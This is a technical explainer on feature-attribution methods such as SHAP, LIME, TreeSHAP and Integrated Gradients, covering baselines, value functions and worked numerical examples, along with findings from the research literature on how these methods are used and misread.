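# Feature-attribution methods for explaining machine learning models: how they are defined and how organisations use them

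## What a feature attribution is

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for how much each part of an input contributed to one output of a machine learning model. Suppose a bank's model estimates that an applicant has a 40 per cent chance of repaying a loan. A feature attribution assigns one number to her income, another to her age and another to her existing debts, so a loan officer can see which of these lowered the estimate. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for computing feature attributions, and among the best known are LIME, SHAP (which builds on Shapley values, an idea from game theory) and Integrated Gradients. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) found that the organisations they interviewed used feature attribution more often than any other kind of explanation.

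The model, written f, is a function fitted to data. It takes an input x with d features, x1 to xd, and returns an output f(x). Attribution needs that output to be a single number. The loan model already returns one, but a classifier that sorts photographs into a thousand classes returns a thousand scores, and the user must pick one. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, weather models, which return a whole state of the atmosphere. The user must choose one element of that state or combine several into a sum or a mean, and combining them can hide structure that the separate outputs would reveal.

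The user also chooses what counts as a feature. An image can be divided into pixels or patches, and a text into words or fragments of words. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a hypothetical lending case in which a model rejects Ann, who is 30, and the model's vendor wants to know whether her age was the reason. When age is entered as a raw number, SHAP gives it high importance, probably because 30 is low among the people in the vendor's data. When age is grouped into ranges, its importance for Ann falls, though the classifier is the same. The paper treats this as a possible attack, since a vendor could use the grouping to make age look unimportant.

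### The explanation function

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) represents feature attribution as an explanation function g. The function takes a model f and an input x and returns d scores, so that g(f, x) = (φ1, …, φd), where φi is the attribution for feature xi. Because the scores depend on the model as well as the input, two banks with different models can get different attributions for the same applicant without either having made a mistake.

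A small case shows why there is more than one such function. Take the model

f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2²

at the input (1, 2). The first term comes to 2 and the second to 4, so the output is 6. At the input (0, 0) the output is 0. How should one divide the 6 between x1 and x2?

The 2 from the first term belongs to x1, but the 4 is harder to assign because it depends on both features. Starting from (0, 0), changing x1 alone raises the output to 2, and changing x2 alone leaves it at 0. Starting from (1, 2), setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 6, and setting x2 to zero lowers it by 4. The forward changes add up to 2 and the backward changes to 10, and neither total is 6. Even when the formula is fully known, dividing the 4 between the features requires a rule, and each attribution method has its own.

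### The baseline, a third argument

The input (0, 0) in that example is the baseline, the reference input against which one compares a prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, defines an attribution as always "relative to a baseline". It argues that people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened in its absence, so a model needs some input that stands for absence. It suggests a black picture for image models and, for text models, a vector of zeros in place of the words.

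Other definitions do not include the baseline. Bhatt and colleagues define an attribution as g(f, x) and introduce a baseline only later, when they test an explanation by setting some features to a baseline value and watching the output. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) starts from the same two arguments and defines a feature attribution method as any mapping from an input and a model to d real numbers. This definition is broad enough to include a rule that always returns zeros, so it has to be narrowed by axioms, which are properties required of the mapping. One of these axioms, completeness, introduces the baseline by requiring the scores to add up to the output minus the baseline output.

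Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. For example, if a model returns 5 for every input, no feature affects the output, so every feature should score 0, yet completeness requires the scores to add up to 5. With a baseline, the scores must instead add up to the output minus the baseline output, which is 0. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) also keeps two arguments, and handles the baseline through a separate function that replaces chosen features, for instance by adding noise.

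*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) includes the baseline explicitly in the form of a method, Φ(f, μ, x), where μ is a probability distribution over inputs. (If a model has several outputs, each feature gets one score per output.) This notation covers the common cases. SHAP typically uses the training data as μ, while Integrated Gradients usually puts all the weight on one input. The plain gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes, does not depend on μ.

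The two notations are compatible, since fixing μ in advance leaves a function of f and x. But a zero baseline and an average-applicant baseline give two different explanation functions g, and a reader who sees only the method's name on a chart cannot tell which was used. In the small example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the attributions even though the model and the prediction stay the same. The baseline output is now 2, so there are 4 units to divide instead of 6. Because x1 has the same value in the input and the baseline, it accounts for none of the difference, and all 4 units go to x2.

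Real models behave in the same way. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Mamalakis and co-workers, who trained a network to predict the global mean temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. With a baseline of zero, the scores explained why the network predicted 15.4°C rather than 0°C, and they were spread broadly over the tropics and subtropics. With the average of 1850 to 1880 as the baseline, they explained why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and they highlighted land and the mid-latitude oceans. With 2025 as the baseline, there was a gap of only 0.3°C to explain, and the scores were small. Higgs and colleagues regard all three baselines as physically defensible.

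Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, therefore call this dependence a failure only if a researcher hides the baseline or presents the result as the only correct one. That seems right in principle, but in practice readers of the scores may not know that there was a choice of baseline, and some methods make it for the user. For example, multiplying each feature by its gradient amounts to a comparison with an input of all zeros. Analysts often rescale the data first so that every feature averages zero, and the all-zeros input then represents the average case.

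### Reading the scores

A positive score means that the feature raised the output relative to the baseline, and a negative score means that it lowered it. If a method satisfies completeness, the scores are in the units of the output, such as percentage points of repayment probability. One company in the interviews by Bhatt and colleagues converts the scores into signed percentages, so an explanation might state that age decided 55 per cent of the outcome. These percentages are easy to read, but they omit the total difference from the baseline, so a reader cannot tell whether age accounted for 55 per cent of a large difference or of a trivial one.

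A score does not predict what would happen if the feature changed further. In the example, raising x1 from 1 to 2 adds 6 to the output, and raising x2 from 2 to 3 adds 5. Two scores that add up to 6 cannot match both changes. The sign of a score can also mislead. Take a model with one feature, f(x) = 4x − x², and a baseline of 0. At x = 3 the output is 3, and completeness gives the feature a score of +3, yet raising x to 4 lowers the output to 0. At x = 4 the score is 0, yet raising x to 5 lowers the output to −5. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a large class of methods including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a positive score does not in general mean that the output rises with the feature, and a zero score does not in general mean that the feature has no effect.

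These are all local explanations, which concern one prediction. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over many inputs. The difference matters because a feature can have a large effect at one input and none at another. In the example model, changing x2 makes a large difference at (1, 2), but at (0, 2) the output stays at 0 whatever x2 is. Analysts often produce a global explanation by averaging local scores. The company in the percentages example planned to do this for each group of applicants, so that it could find, for instance, that age mattered most on average among people the model turned down. If a feature helps half the applicants and harms the rest, its average signed score can be near zero. Averaging the absolute values avoids this cancellation but no longer shows whether the feature helped or harmed applicants.

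Feature attribution is also "post hoc", meaning that someone trains a model first and applies the explanation function afterwards. The alternative is a model that people can read directly, such as a linear regression, a short decision tree or a generalised additive model (GAM), which is a sum of one curve per feature. There is no dispute about how to divide a GAM's output among its features. Each feature's contribution is the height of its curve at the input minus the height at the baseline, and the contributions add up to the total change in output. The example model is not a GAM because its second term multiplies the two features together, and complex models contain many such interactions.

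### The model and the world

An attribution describes f, which may not describe the world accurately. Much misuse of attributions comes from treating them as descriptions of the world. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several meanings of "irrelevant" when applied to a feature: the model's function does not depend on it, it carries no statistical information about the outcome, predictions would be as good without it, or intervening on it would not change the outcome. A feature can be irrelevant in one of these senses and relevant in another.

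Two of their examples show how much the senses can differ. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal, like the readings of two thermometers that always agree, and the outcome equals their shared value. A model that returns x2 and a model that returns the average of x1 and x2 both predict the outcome perfectly. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives x1 nothing under the first model and half the output under the second, even though x1 has the same relationship to the outcome in both cases. The scores differ because they depend only on the model, the input and the baseline, as Raskutti and colleagues note.

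A feature's attribution can also differ from its causal effect. In another of their examples, X determines M, and M determines Y. X could be the dose of a drug, M its level in the blood and Y the patient's response. Changing the dose changes the response, but once the blood level is known, the dose adds nothing to the prediction. A model can therefore ignore the dose without losing accuracy, and a correct attribution for that model gives the dose a score of zero. The score describes the model correctly, but a doctor who concluded from it that the dose does not matter to the patient would be wrong.

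Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, find that the opposite error also occurs. Shapley values computed from data alone can show spurious associations in problems with as few as two features, because taking one feature into account when assessing another can create an association with no causal basis. Correcting this requires knowledge of how the data were generated, which the data do not contain. Even so, Sarpong and Commey report that researchers in published applied papers interpret attributions as causes, or as rankings of what matters in the underlying phenomenon.

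Even when a model predicts accurately, its attributions may not show how the variables affect the real system. Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that serve as a standard model of chaos. The network fitted held-out data almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9999. Because they had the true equations, they could compute each variable's true effect on the forecast and compare it with the network's attributions. Agreement tended to be worst in the stable regions, where the forecasts were best. They suggest that errors grow slowly there, so a network can learn the wrong dependencies and still forecast well.

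A description of the model can still be useful. A bank that wants to know whether its model penalises age needs information about the model, because it could not learn this from the true causes of default.

Judging whether attributions deliver such facts, and whether people can use them, requires several kinds of evidence. A proof covers every model that meets its assumptions, but it doesn't show how often the awkward cases arise in practice. Researchers can learn some of this from trained models, by altering features and recording how the output changes, or by running several methods on the same prediction. Neither proofs nor these computations involve a human reader. Watching data scientists do a set task lets researchers see misreadings as they happen, though usually with few participants and in an artificial setting. Interviews get closer to real workplaces but depend on what people remember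 and are willing to tell. Experiments with recipients, such as loan applicants or doctors, can test whether an attribution changes what they understand or decide. Surveys of practitioners show how widespread a practice or an opinion is, but not whether the method works.

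## Methods that remove or alter features: Shapley values and LIME

A direct way to measure what a feature contributes to an output is to remove the feature and see how the output changes. SHAP, LIME and many less familiar methods are based on this idea. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 such methods and shows that three choices define each one: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to record (usually the prediction, but sometimes the model's error), and how to turn the recorded values into a result for each feature. Methods with quite different names often differ in only one of these choices, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining them.

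Removal takes some thought, because most models need a value for every feature. A bank's model cannot run on an application with the income left blank. Every method in this family therefore needs a value function, written v(S), which is a rule for what the model's output counts as when only the features in the set S are known. The simplest rule puts the baseline value in place of each unknown feature. For the example model f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2² at the input (1, 2), with baseline (0, 0), it gives four numbers:

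v(none) = 0, v(1) = 2, v(2) = 0, v(both) = 6

The crudest way to summarise these numbers is to remove one feature at a time from the full input. Analysts do this with images by blanking out one patch after another, a method called occlusion. Removing one feature at a time gives the scores of 6 and 4 computed earlier. Their sum is too high because the model's second term disappears when either feature is removed, so both scores include it. The method can also give features too little credit. If two features carry the same information and the model needs only one of them, removing either doesn't change the output, and both score zero.

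### The Shapley value

The Shapley value deals with both problems by averaging over every order in which the features could become known. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. In feature attribution, the features are the players and v is the winnings. For each order, the calculation starts with no features known, adds them one at a time, and credits each feature with the change in v when it joins. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders.

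Two features can join in two orders. If x1 joins first, it raises v from 0 to 2, and x2 then raises v to 6, so x1 gets a credit of 2 and x2 gets 4. If x2 joins first, it leaves v at 0, and x1 then raises v to 6, so x1 gets 6 and x2 gets 0. The average credits are 4 for x1 and 2 for x2.

With more features, many orders lead to the same change in v, and the general formula groups them together:

φi = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

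The sum runs over every set S that does not contain feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before i. The second bracket is the change in v when feature i joins S. In the example, the share is 1/2 for each of the two sets, so φ1 = ½·(2 − 0) + ½·(6 − 0) = 4.

In any one order, the credits add up to v(all) − v(none), so the average credits do too. This is the completeness property. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies this property and three further axioms. In the example, x1 gets all of the first term, which is 2, and the two features share the second term, which is 4, equally. The equal split is a convention for sharing joint effects, since nothing in the formula x1·x2² makes x1 responsible for exactly half of it.

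With the baseline at (1, 0), x2 receives all 4 units, as in the earlier calculation. The attribution changes from (4, 2) to (0, 4), which reverses the ranking of the two features.

### Three value functions

Shapley's formula works for any value function v. Sarpong and Commey write that the choice of v is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution. Three value functions are common. In the formulas below, x_S means the input's values for the features in S, and "rest" means the other features.

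Single reference: v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest), where b is one fixed baseline input.

In the interventional version, v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ] is the model's average output when the features in S keep their known values and the remaining features take values drawn from the data, regardless of those known values.

Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ], the average output over cases that share the known values.

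Suppose the bank wants v for an applicant's age alone, and she is 22. Under the single-reference function, the bank fills in one fixed income, perhaps the average. Under the interventional function it fills in the incomes of all past applicants in turn, including the 60-year-olds, and averages the outputs. Under the conditional function it uses only the incomes of people aged 22. ("Interventional" here refers to setting the model's inputs. Nobody changes anything about the applicant.)

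If the features are independent, the interventional and conditional functions agree. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines linear models with dependent features. In a linear model, a feature's interventional score is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its mean. For the model x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 at the input (1, 1, 1), with all means at 0, the scores are 1, 2 and 3. Conditional scores also depend on the correlations. If x2 and x3 are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and x1 is independent of both, the conditional score is 2 + ρ/2 for x2 and 3 − ρ/2 for x3. As the correlation approaches 1, both scores approach 2.5.

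The interventional and conditional attributions differ most when one feature duplicates another and the model uses only one of them. Suppose f(x1, x2) = x1, x2 equals x1 in every case in the data, and both have mean 0. At the input (1, 1), both value functions give v(none) = 0, v(1) = 1 and v(both) = 1, and they differ only on v(2). The interventional function sets x2 to 1 and draws x1 from the whole dataset, so v(2) is the mean of x1, which is 0. The conditional function draws x1 only from cases where x2 is 1, so v(2) is 1. The interventional attribution is therefore (1, 0), and the conditional attribution is (1/2, 1/2).

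### True to the model or true to the data

The case for (1, 0) is that the model never uses x2, so a score of 1/2 for x2 would mislead someone who wants to know how this particular model works. Chen and colleagues call attributions like (1, 0) "true to the model", and they recommend them for rejected loan applicants, who want to know what would change the decision.

They tested the idea with a logistic regression trained on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by score, then set up to ten features to their means, one at a time, and recorded the predicted risk of default. The risk fell much faster under the interventional ranking than under the conditional one. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional score equals the change from setting the feature to its mean. Still, the test shows that an applicant who followed the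 conditional ranking could work on changing features that barely affect the model.

The argument for (1/2, 1/2) is that the interventional function depends on the model's output for inputs that never occur. For example, computing v(2) involves evaluating the model at x1 = −1 and x2 = 1. The model f = x1 behaves sensibly on such inputs, but another model may not. The model f(x1, x2) = x1 + 10·(x1 − x2) makes the same prediction as f = x1 on every real case, because the two features are always equal and the second term is therefore zero. Its conditional attribution at (1, 1) is still (1/2, 1/2), but its interventional attribution is (11, −10), entirely because of how it behaves on inputs that never occur.

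*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that such inputs arise easily in practice, for instance when an analyst adds the product of two features as a third. It also cites Slack and co-workers, who exploited the weakness by building models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP generates, so that the attributions look fair.

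Covert and colleagues also argue that if a model estimates the chance of an outcome given all the features, v(S) should estimate the chance given only the features in S. They prove that, for a given distribution of the data, only the conditional function does this without breaking the laws of probability. The argument is sound if v(S) is meant to be a good prediction from partial information, but it has less force if the aim is to learn which inputs the program uses.

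Conditional scores can also show that a model relies on a feature indirectly. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index still received a conditional score, because it correlates with the features in the model. An auditor could use this to check whether a model depends on a sensitive feature through proxies, although Chen and colleagues note that checking the correlations directly would also work.

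However, the scores depend on which features the analyst includes. Kumar and colleagues show this with a redundant copy of a feature. Suppose that two features have conditional values of 0, 2, 0 and 6, as in the first example, so that their scores are 4 and 2. Adding an exact copy of the second feature raises the first feature's score to 4.67 and gives the second feature and its copy 0.67 each, or 1.33 together, even though the model's predictions are unchanged. If the second feature is sensitive and the copy is an innocuous proxy, two fairness audits of the same model can produce different scores for the sensitive feature, depending on whether the auditor included the proxy.

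Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on the purpose, and they illustrate being "true to the data" with an example from cancer research. They took gene activity measured in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response driven by 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did, because they gave credit to the dropped genes. But interventional scores did about as well when applied to an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional scores took six hours. A scientist in this position may find it easier to change the model than the value function.

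Neither the interventional nor the conditional value function represents causes. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* with a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. When only education is known, the interventional function draws age and seniority from the whole workforce, which ignores education's effect on seniority. The conditional function captures that effect, but it also shifts the distribution of age, even though education does not change a person's age. The paper instead uses a causal value function, which is the expected salary if someone set the known features to their values. This function requires a diagram of which variables affect which others, and the data alone are seldom enough to determine it.

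Even with such a diagram, researchers disagree about how to divide the credit. In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that existing causal variants assign credit incorrectly in a case with only two features. They propose scoring the arrows in the diagram instead of the features.

"SHAP values" can refer to values based on either function. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, defines them with the conditional function. It then approximates that function by assuming that the features are independent, which turns it into the interventional function. Kumar and colleagues therefore list what each algorithm aims for separately from what it estimates. The two differ for KernelSHAP, the general-purpose algorithm in the SHAP package.

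### Computing Shapley values

The exact formula needs v for every subset of the features, and d features have 2^d subsets. Ten features have about a thousand subsets, 20 have about a million and 30 have about a billion. Under the interventional function, each value of v is an average over many runs of the model. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 features.

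One way to reduce the computation is to average the credits over a random sample of orders. The estimate is right on average, but halving its error takes about four times as many orders. In the two-feature example, a single order would give either (2, 4) or (6, 0), both far from (4, 2). Parafita and colleagues recommend storing each v once computed, because the same subsets recur.

KernelSHAP uses regression instead. It describes each subset by a list of switches, z1 to zd, where zi is 1 if feature i is known and 0 if it is not. It then fits a linear function g(z) = φ0 + φ1·z1 + … + φd·zd to the values v(S), giving each subset the weight

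(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. Lundberg and Lee prove that, with these weights and all subsets included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

In the example, the weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces g to match v there, so φ0 = 0 and φ1 + φ2 = 6. Each single feature has weight 1/2, so the regression minimises (2 − φ1)² + (0 − φ2)², with φ2 = 6 − φ1. The solution is φ1 = 4 and φ2 = 2.

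The weights are largest for very small and very large subsets. With ten features, a subset of one or nine features has 70 times the weight of a subset of five. In practice KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample of subsets, so its results are estimates and can vary between runs. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared a penalised regression of this kind with averaging over random orders on two decision trees, one using ten features and the other using three out of 100. The regression gave much more accurate estimates for both trees.

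*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, a faster exact method for decision trees. It uses the fact that a tree's output depends only on which leaf the input reaches. Suppose a tree first splits applicants by income. Those with a high income, 60 per cent of the training data, get a repayment estimate of 0.9. The tree then splits the rest by debt, giving 0.2 to the half with high debt and 0.6 to the half with low debt. Consider an applicant with low income and low debt, whose estimate is 0.6.

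TreeSHAP follows the applicant's branch when a feature is known and averages both branches, weighted by their shares of the training data, when it is not. With neither feature known, v = 0.6·0.9 + 0.4·(0.5·0.2 + 0.5·0.6) = 0.70. With only income known, v is 0.40, and with only debt known, it is 0.78. The Shapley values are −0.24 for income and +0.14 for debt. They sum to −0.10, the change in v from 0.70 with neither feature known to 0.60 with both known.

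Computing this one subset at a time would still take exponential time. TreeSHAP instead passes through the tree once, tracking the share of all subsets that would reach each leaf. For T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, the running time grows in proportion to T·L·D². For a thousand trees with 64 leaves each and depth 6, this product is about 2.3 million, even if the data have hundreds of features. When a model adds up the outputs of its trees, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for the individual trees.

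This version of TreeSHAP only approximates the conditional function. In the example, it gives the high-income branch a share of 60 per cent even when the applicant's debt is known to be low, although people with low debt might have higher incomes than average. It also assigns zero to features that the trees never use, as Kumar and colleagues note. For the duplicated feature, a tree that splits only on x1 would produce (1, 0), whereas the true conditional function gives (1/2, 1/2). A second version computes interventional values against a chosen reference dataset, and Sarpong and Commey warn that the two versions give different attributions when features are correlated.

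### LIME

LIME also fits a linear function to the model's outputs on altered inputs, but it gives more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) and designed it to work with any classifier and to produce explanations short enough for a person to read.

LIME begins by describing the input as a list of parts that a person would recognise, each either on or off. For a text the parts are words, and for an image they are patches of similar pixels. It makes altered copies of the input by choosing at random how many parts to keep and which ones, deleting the other words or greying out the other patches. It runs the model on every copy. Then it fits a linear function g to the outputs by minimising

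Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy, and z′ records which parts are on or off in that copy. The copy's weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. Ω(g) is a complexity penalty, which Ribeiro and colleagues use to limit the explanation to at most K parts. In practice they first select K parts with a Lasso, then fit a coefficient for each selected part, and these coefficients are the attribution.

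In one example from the paper that introduced LIME, a classifier trained to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right on 94 per cent of the test posts. LIME showed that for one post the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure alone would not have revealed the problem, because the test posts had the same pattern.

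In the two-feature example, there are four copies. The model returns 6 with both features on, 2 with only x1 on, and 0 for the other two. Suppose the full input has weight 1, each copy with one feature off has weight 1/2, and the copy with both off has weight 1/4. With no penalty, the best fit is g = −1.78 + 4.67·z1 + 2.67·z2, so LIME's scores are about (4.67, 2.67). They add up to 7.33, although the model's output rises by only 6 when both features are turned on. The fit also differs from the model at the input being explained, where g is 5.56 instead of 6.

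With equal weights the scores are (4, 2), the same as the Shapley values. The two always match for models with two features, but not always for models with more. Covert and colleagues show that equal weights always give the Banzhaf value, another quantity from game theory, which averages a feature's effect equally over all subsets. If a model multiplies three features together, then at the input (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/4. The Banzhaf values therefore add up to only 3/4 of the output.

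LIME and KernelSHAP are closely related. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) presents KernelSHAP as one case of fitting a simple model to a complex one near an input. But the two methods define "near" differently. LIME's weights fall steadily as more features are removed, while KernelSHAP gives an input with almost all its features removed as much weight as one with almost none removed.

The width σ controls how fast LIME's weights fall. The table shows the scores in the two-feature example when each removed feature multiplies the weight by a given factor.

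| Factor per removed feature | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very wide) | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 1/2 | 4.67 | 2.67 | 7.33 |
| 1/4 | 5.20 | 3.20 | 8.40 |
| 1/100 (very narrow) | 5.96 | 3.96 | 9.92 |

As the neighbourhood narrows, the scores approach 6 and 4, the results of removing each feature alone. In other models, the neighbourhood's width can change a score's sign. For example, a model might return 0 with both features off, 3 with either one on and 2 with both on. With equal weights, each feature scores +1 because turning it on raises the output by 1 on average. With a very narrow neighbourhood, each scores close to −1 because removing it from the full input raises the output from 2 to 3. Both scores describe the model correctly at different scales, and LIME has no principle for choosing between them. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's weights as heuristic.

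Repeated runs of LIME give different results because it chooses the altered copies at random. With two features, LIME could use all four possible copies, but a text of 100 different words has 2^100, and Ribeiro and colleagues used samples of 5,000 in their timing test. Each sample gives a slightly different regression, and when two words have similar effects, the Lasso may keep one in the first run and the other in the next. Results vary more with a narrow neighbourhood because a few copies dominate the fit. If each removed word halves the weight, for example, a copy with ten words missing counts for about a thousandth as much as the original.

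Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because it weights the samples. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in the fit. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable but not more accurate. Running LIME several times at least shows users which scores are stable.

LIME has a further source of randomness when the data is in tables. By default, it divides each numerical feature into ranges and switches a feature off by drawing a random value from a different range. For example, it replaces an income of £30,000 with one outside that income's range, so the score compares this range with the others. Covert and colleagues object that this does not fully remove the feature, because the replacement value still depends on the original.

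LIME can also fail for reasons unrelated to sampling. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Greying out patches cannot reveal this rule, because the tone covers the whole image. They also warn that no linear function will fit well if the model is strongly curved even close to the input. LIME can measure how well its function fits the sampled copies, and they suggest reporting this figure to the user.

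### From local scores to global rankings

*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) describes how the SHAP package and InterpretML, another widely used toolkit, turn local scores into a global explanation. Both compute scores for every case in the training data, average their absolute values for each feature, and rank the features by the result. All ten developers interviewed for the paper used such rankings.

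An average doesn't show whether a feature matters a little for everyone or a lot for a few people. A feature that scores 10 for one person in ten and 0 for the rest has the same average as one that scores 1 for everybody. Okeson and colleagues found this pattern in a model that uses US census data to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. Capital gains had the third-highest average, 0.73, but were among the three most important features for only 20 per cent of people. Weekly working hours had a lower average, 0.43, but were in the top three for 34 per cent.

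Capital losses ranked eighth by average score but second by range, the gap between a feature's highest and lowest scores, because a few people had unusually large losses. A developer who looked only at the top of the standard ranking could miss a data error in that feature, or a group of people whom the model treats differently. Okeson and colleagues suggest showing several rankings side by side, including one by range and one by how often a feature reaches the top three.

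The value function also affects the ranking. If a dataset records income in two nearly identical columns, conditional scores divide the credit between them, so each column may rank below a feature that matters less than income.

The average absolute score measures how far a feature moves the predictions up or down, whether or not this makes them more accurate. SAGE, a related method, applies the Shapley formula to the model's error over a whole dataset. If a model has learned to rely on noise, the noisy feature can rank near the top by average absolute score and still have a negative SAGE value, because the predictions would be more accurate without it.

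## Methods that use gradients

SHAP and LIME run a model many times on altered inputs. With a neural network, an analyst can instead score every feature using gradients. A feature's gradient is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Deep-learning software already computes gradients to train networks, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the input features, even for a small colour photograph with 150,000 numbers.

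For the example model f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2², the gradients are

∂f/∂x1 = 2 + x2² and ∂f/∂x2 = 2·x1·x2

At the input (1, 2), the gradients are 6 for x1 and 4 for x2, so raising x1 by 0.01 raises the output by 0.06, and raising x2 by 0.01 raises it by about 0.04. Removing one feature at a time also gave 6 and 4, but this is a coincidence. At (1, 3), the gradients are 11 and 6, while removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 11 and 9.

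Plain gradients depend on the units of measurement. If a bank records income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, the gradient for income shrinks to a thousandth of its size, so ranking income against age by gradient makes little sense. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value solves this problem. Gradient times input gives (6·1, 4·2) = (6, 8), which reverses the ranking. The scores add up to 14, although the output is only 6. The excess comes from the model's second term, which contributes 4 to the output. The method assigns all 4 to x1 and another 8 to x2, because x2 is squared.

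In a linear model with no constant term, the gradient-times-input scores add up exactly to the output, because each score is a feature's coefficient times its value. In other models, the gap between the sum of the scores and the output depends on how strongly the function curves.

### Where the output has flattened out

Both methods fail when the output has stopped changing with a feature that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns its input x when x is at most 1, and returns 1 for any larger x. Increasing x from a baseline of 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient and gradient times input are both zero.

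This happens often in image classifiers. Once a network gives a picture a high score for "goldfinch", a slight change to any pixel barely affects that score. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows this by fading a photograph in from black and plotting the classifier's score for the correct class. The score climbs early, while the picture is still dark, and then levels off. The informative gradients therefore come from the dim images rather than the photograph itself.

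### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients collects the gradients along the whole route from the baseline b to the input x:

φi = (xi − bi) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α·(x − b))/∂xi dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the feature's average gradient along that line, and the method multiplies it by the feature's change from baseline to input. In the flattened model, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average is 1/2, and multiplying by the change of 2 gives the correct score of 1.

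In the two-feature example with baseline (0, 0), the point at α is (α, 2α). The gradients there are 2 + 4α² for x1 and 4α² for x2, and their averages along the path are 10/3 and 4/3. Multiplying these by the changes in x1 and x2, which are 1 and 2, gives scores of 10/3 and 8/3, which add up to 6.

A computer usually cannot solve the integral exactly, so it takes m equally spaced points on the line, computes the gradient at each, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by xi − bi. The table shows the result for the example, with the input itself as the last point.

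| Steps (m) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 8.00 | 14.00 |
| 4 | 3.88 | 3.75 | 7.63 |
| 20 | 3.44 | 2.87 | 6.31 |
| 100 | 3.35 | 2.71 | 6.06 |
| Exact | 3.33 | 2.67 | 6.00 |

With one step and a zero baseline, the method is gradient times input, as *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) also points out. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total of the scores within 5 per cent of the correct figure, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to compare the total with the output minus the baseline output, and to add steps if the two differ. The check is worth making, but it can miss errors in individual scores that cancel out in the total.

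Using more steps to approximate the integral does not help if the model's output jumps. Suppose a model returns 0 for x below 0.5 and 1 above it. The gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so Integrated Gradients gives x a score of zero, even though x alone causes the change. The output of a decision tree changes only in such jumps, so gradient methods are of no use for decision trees.

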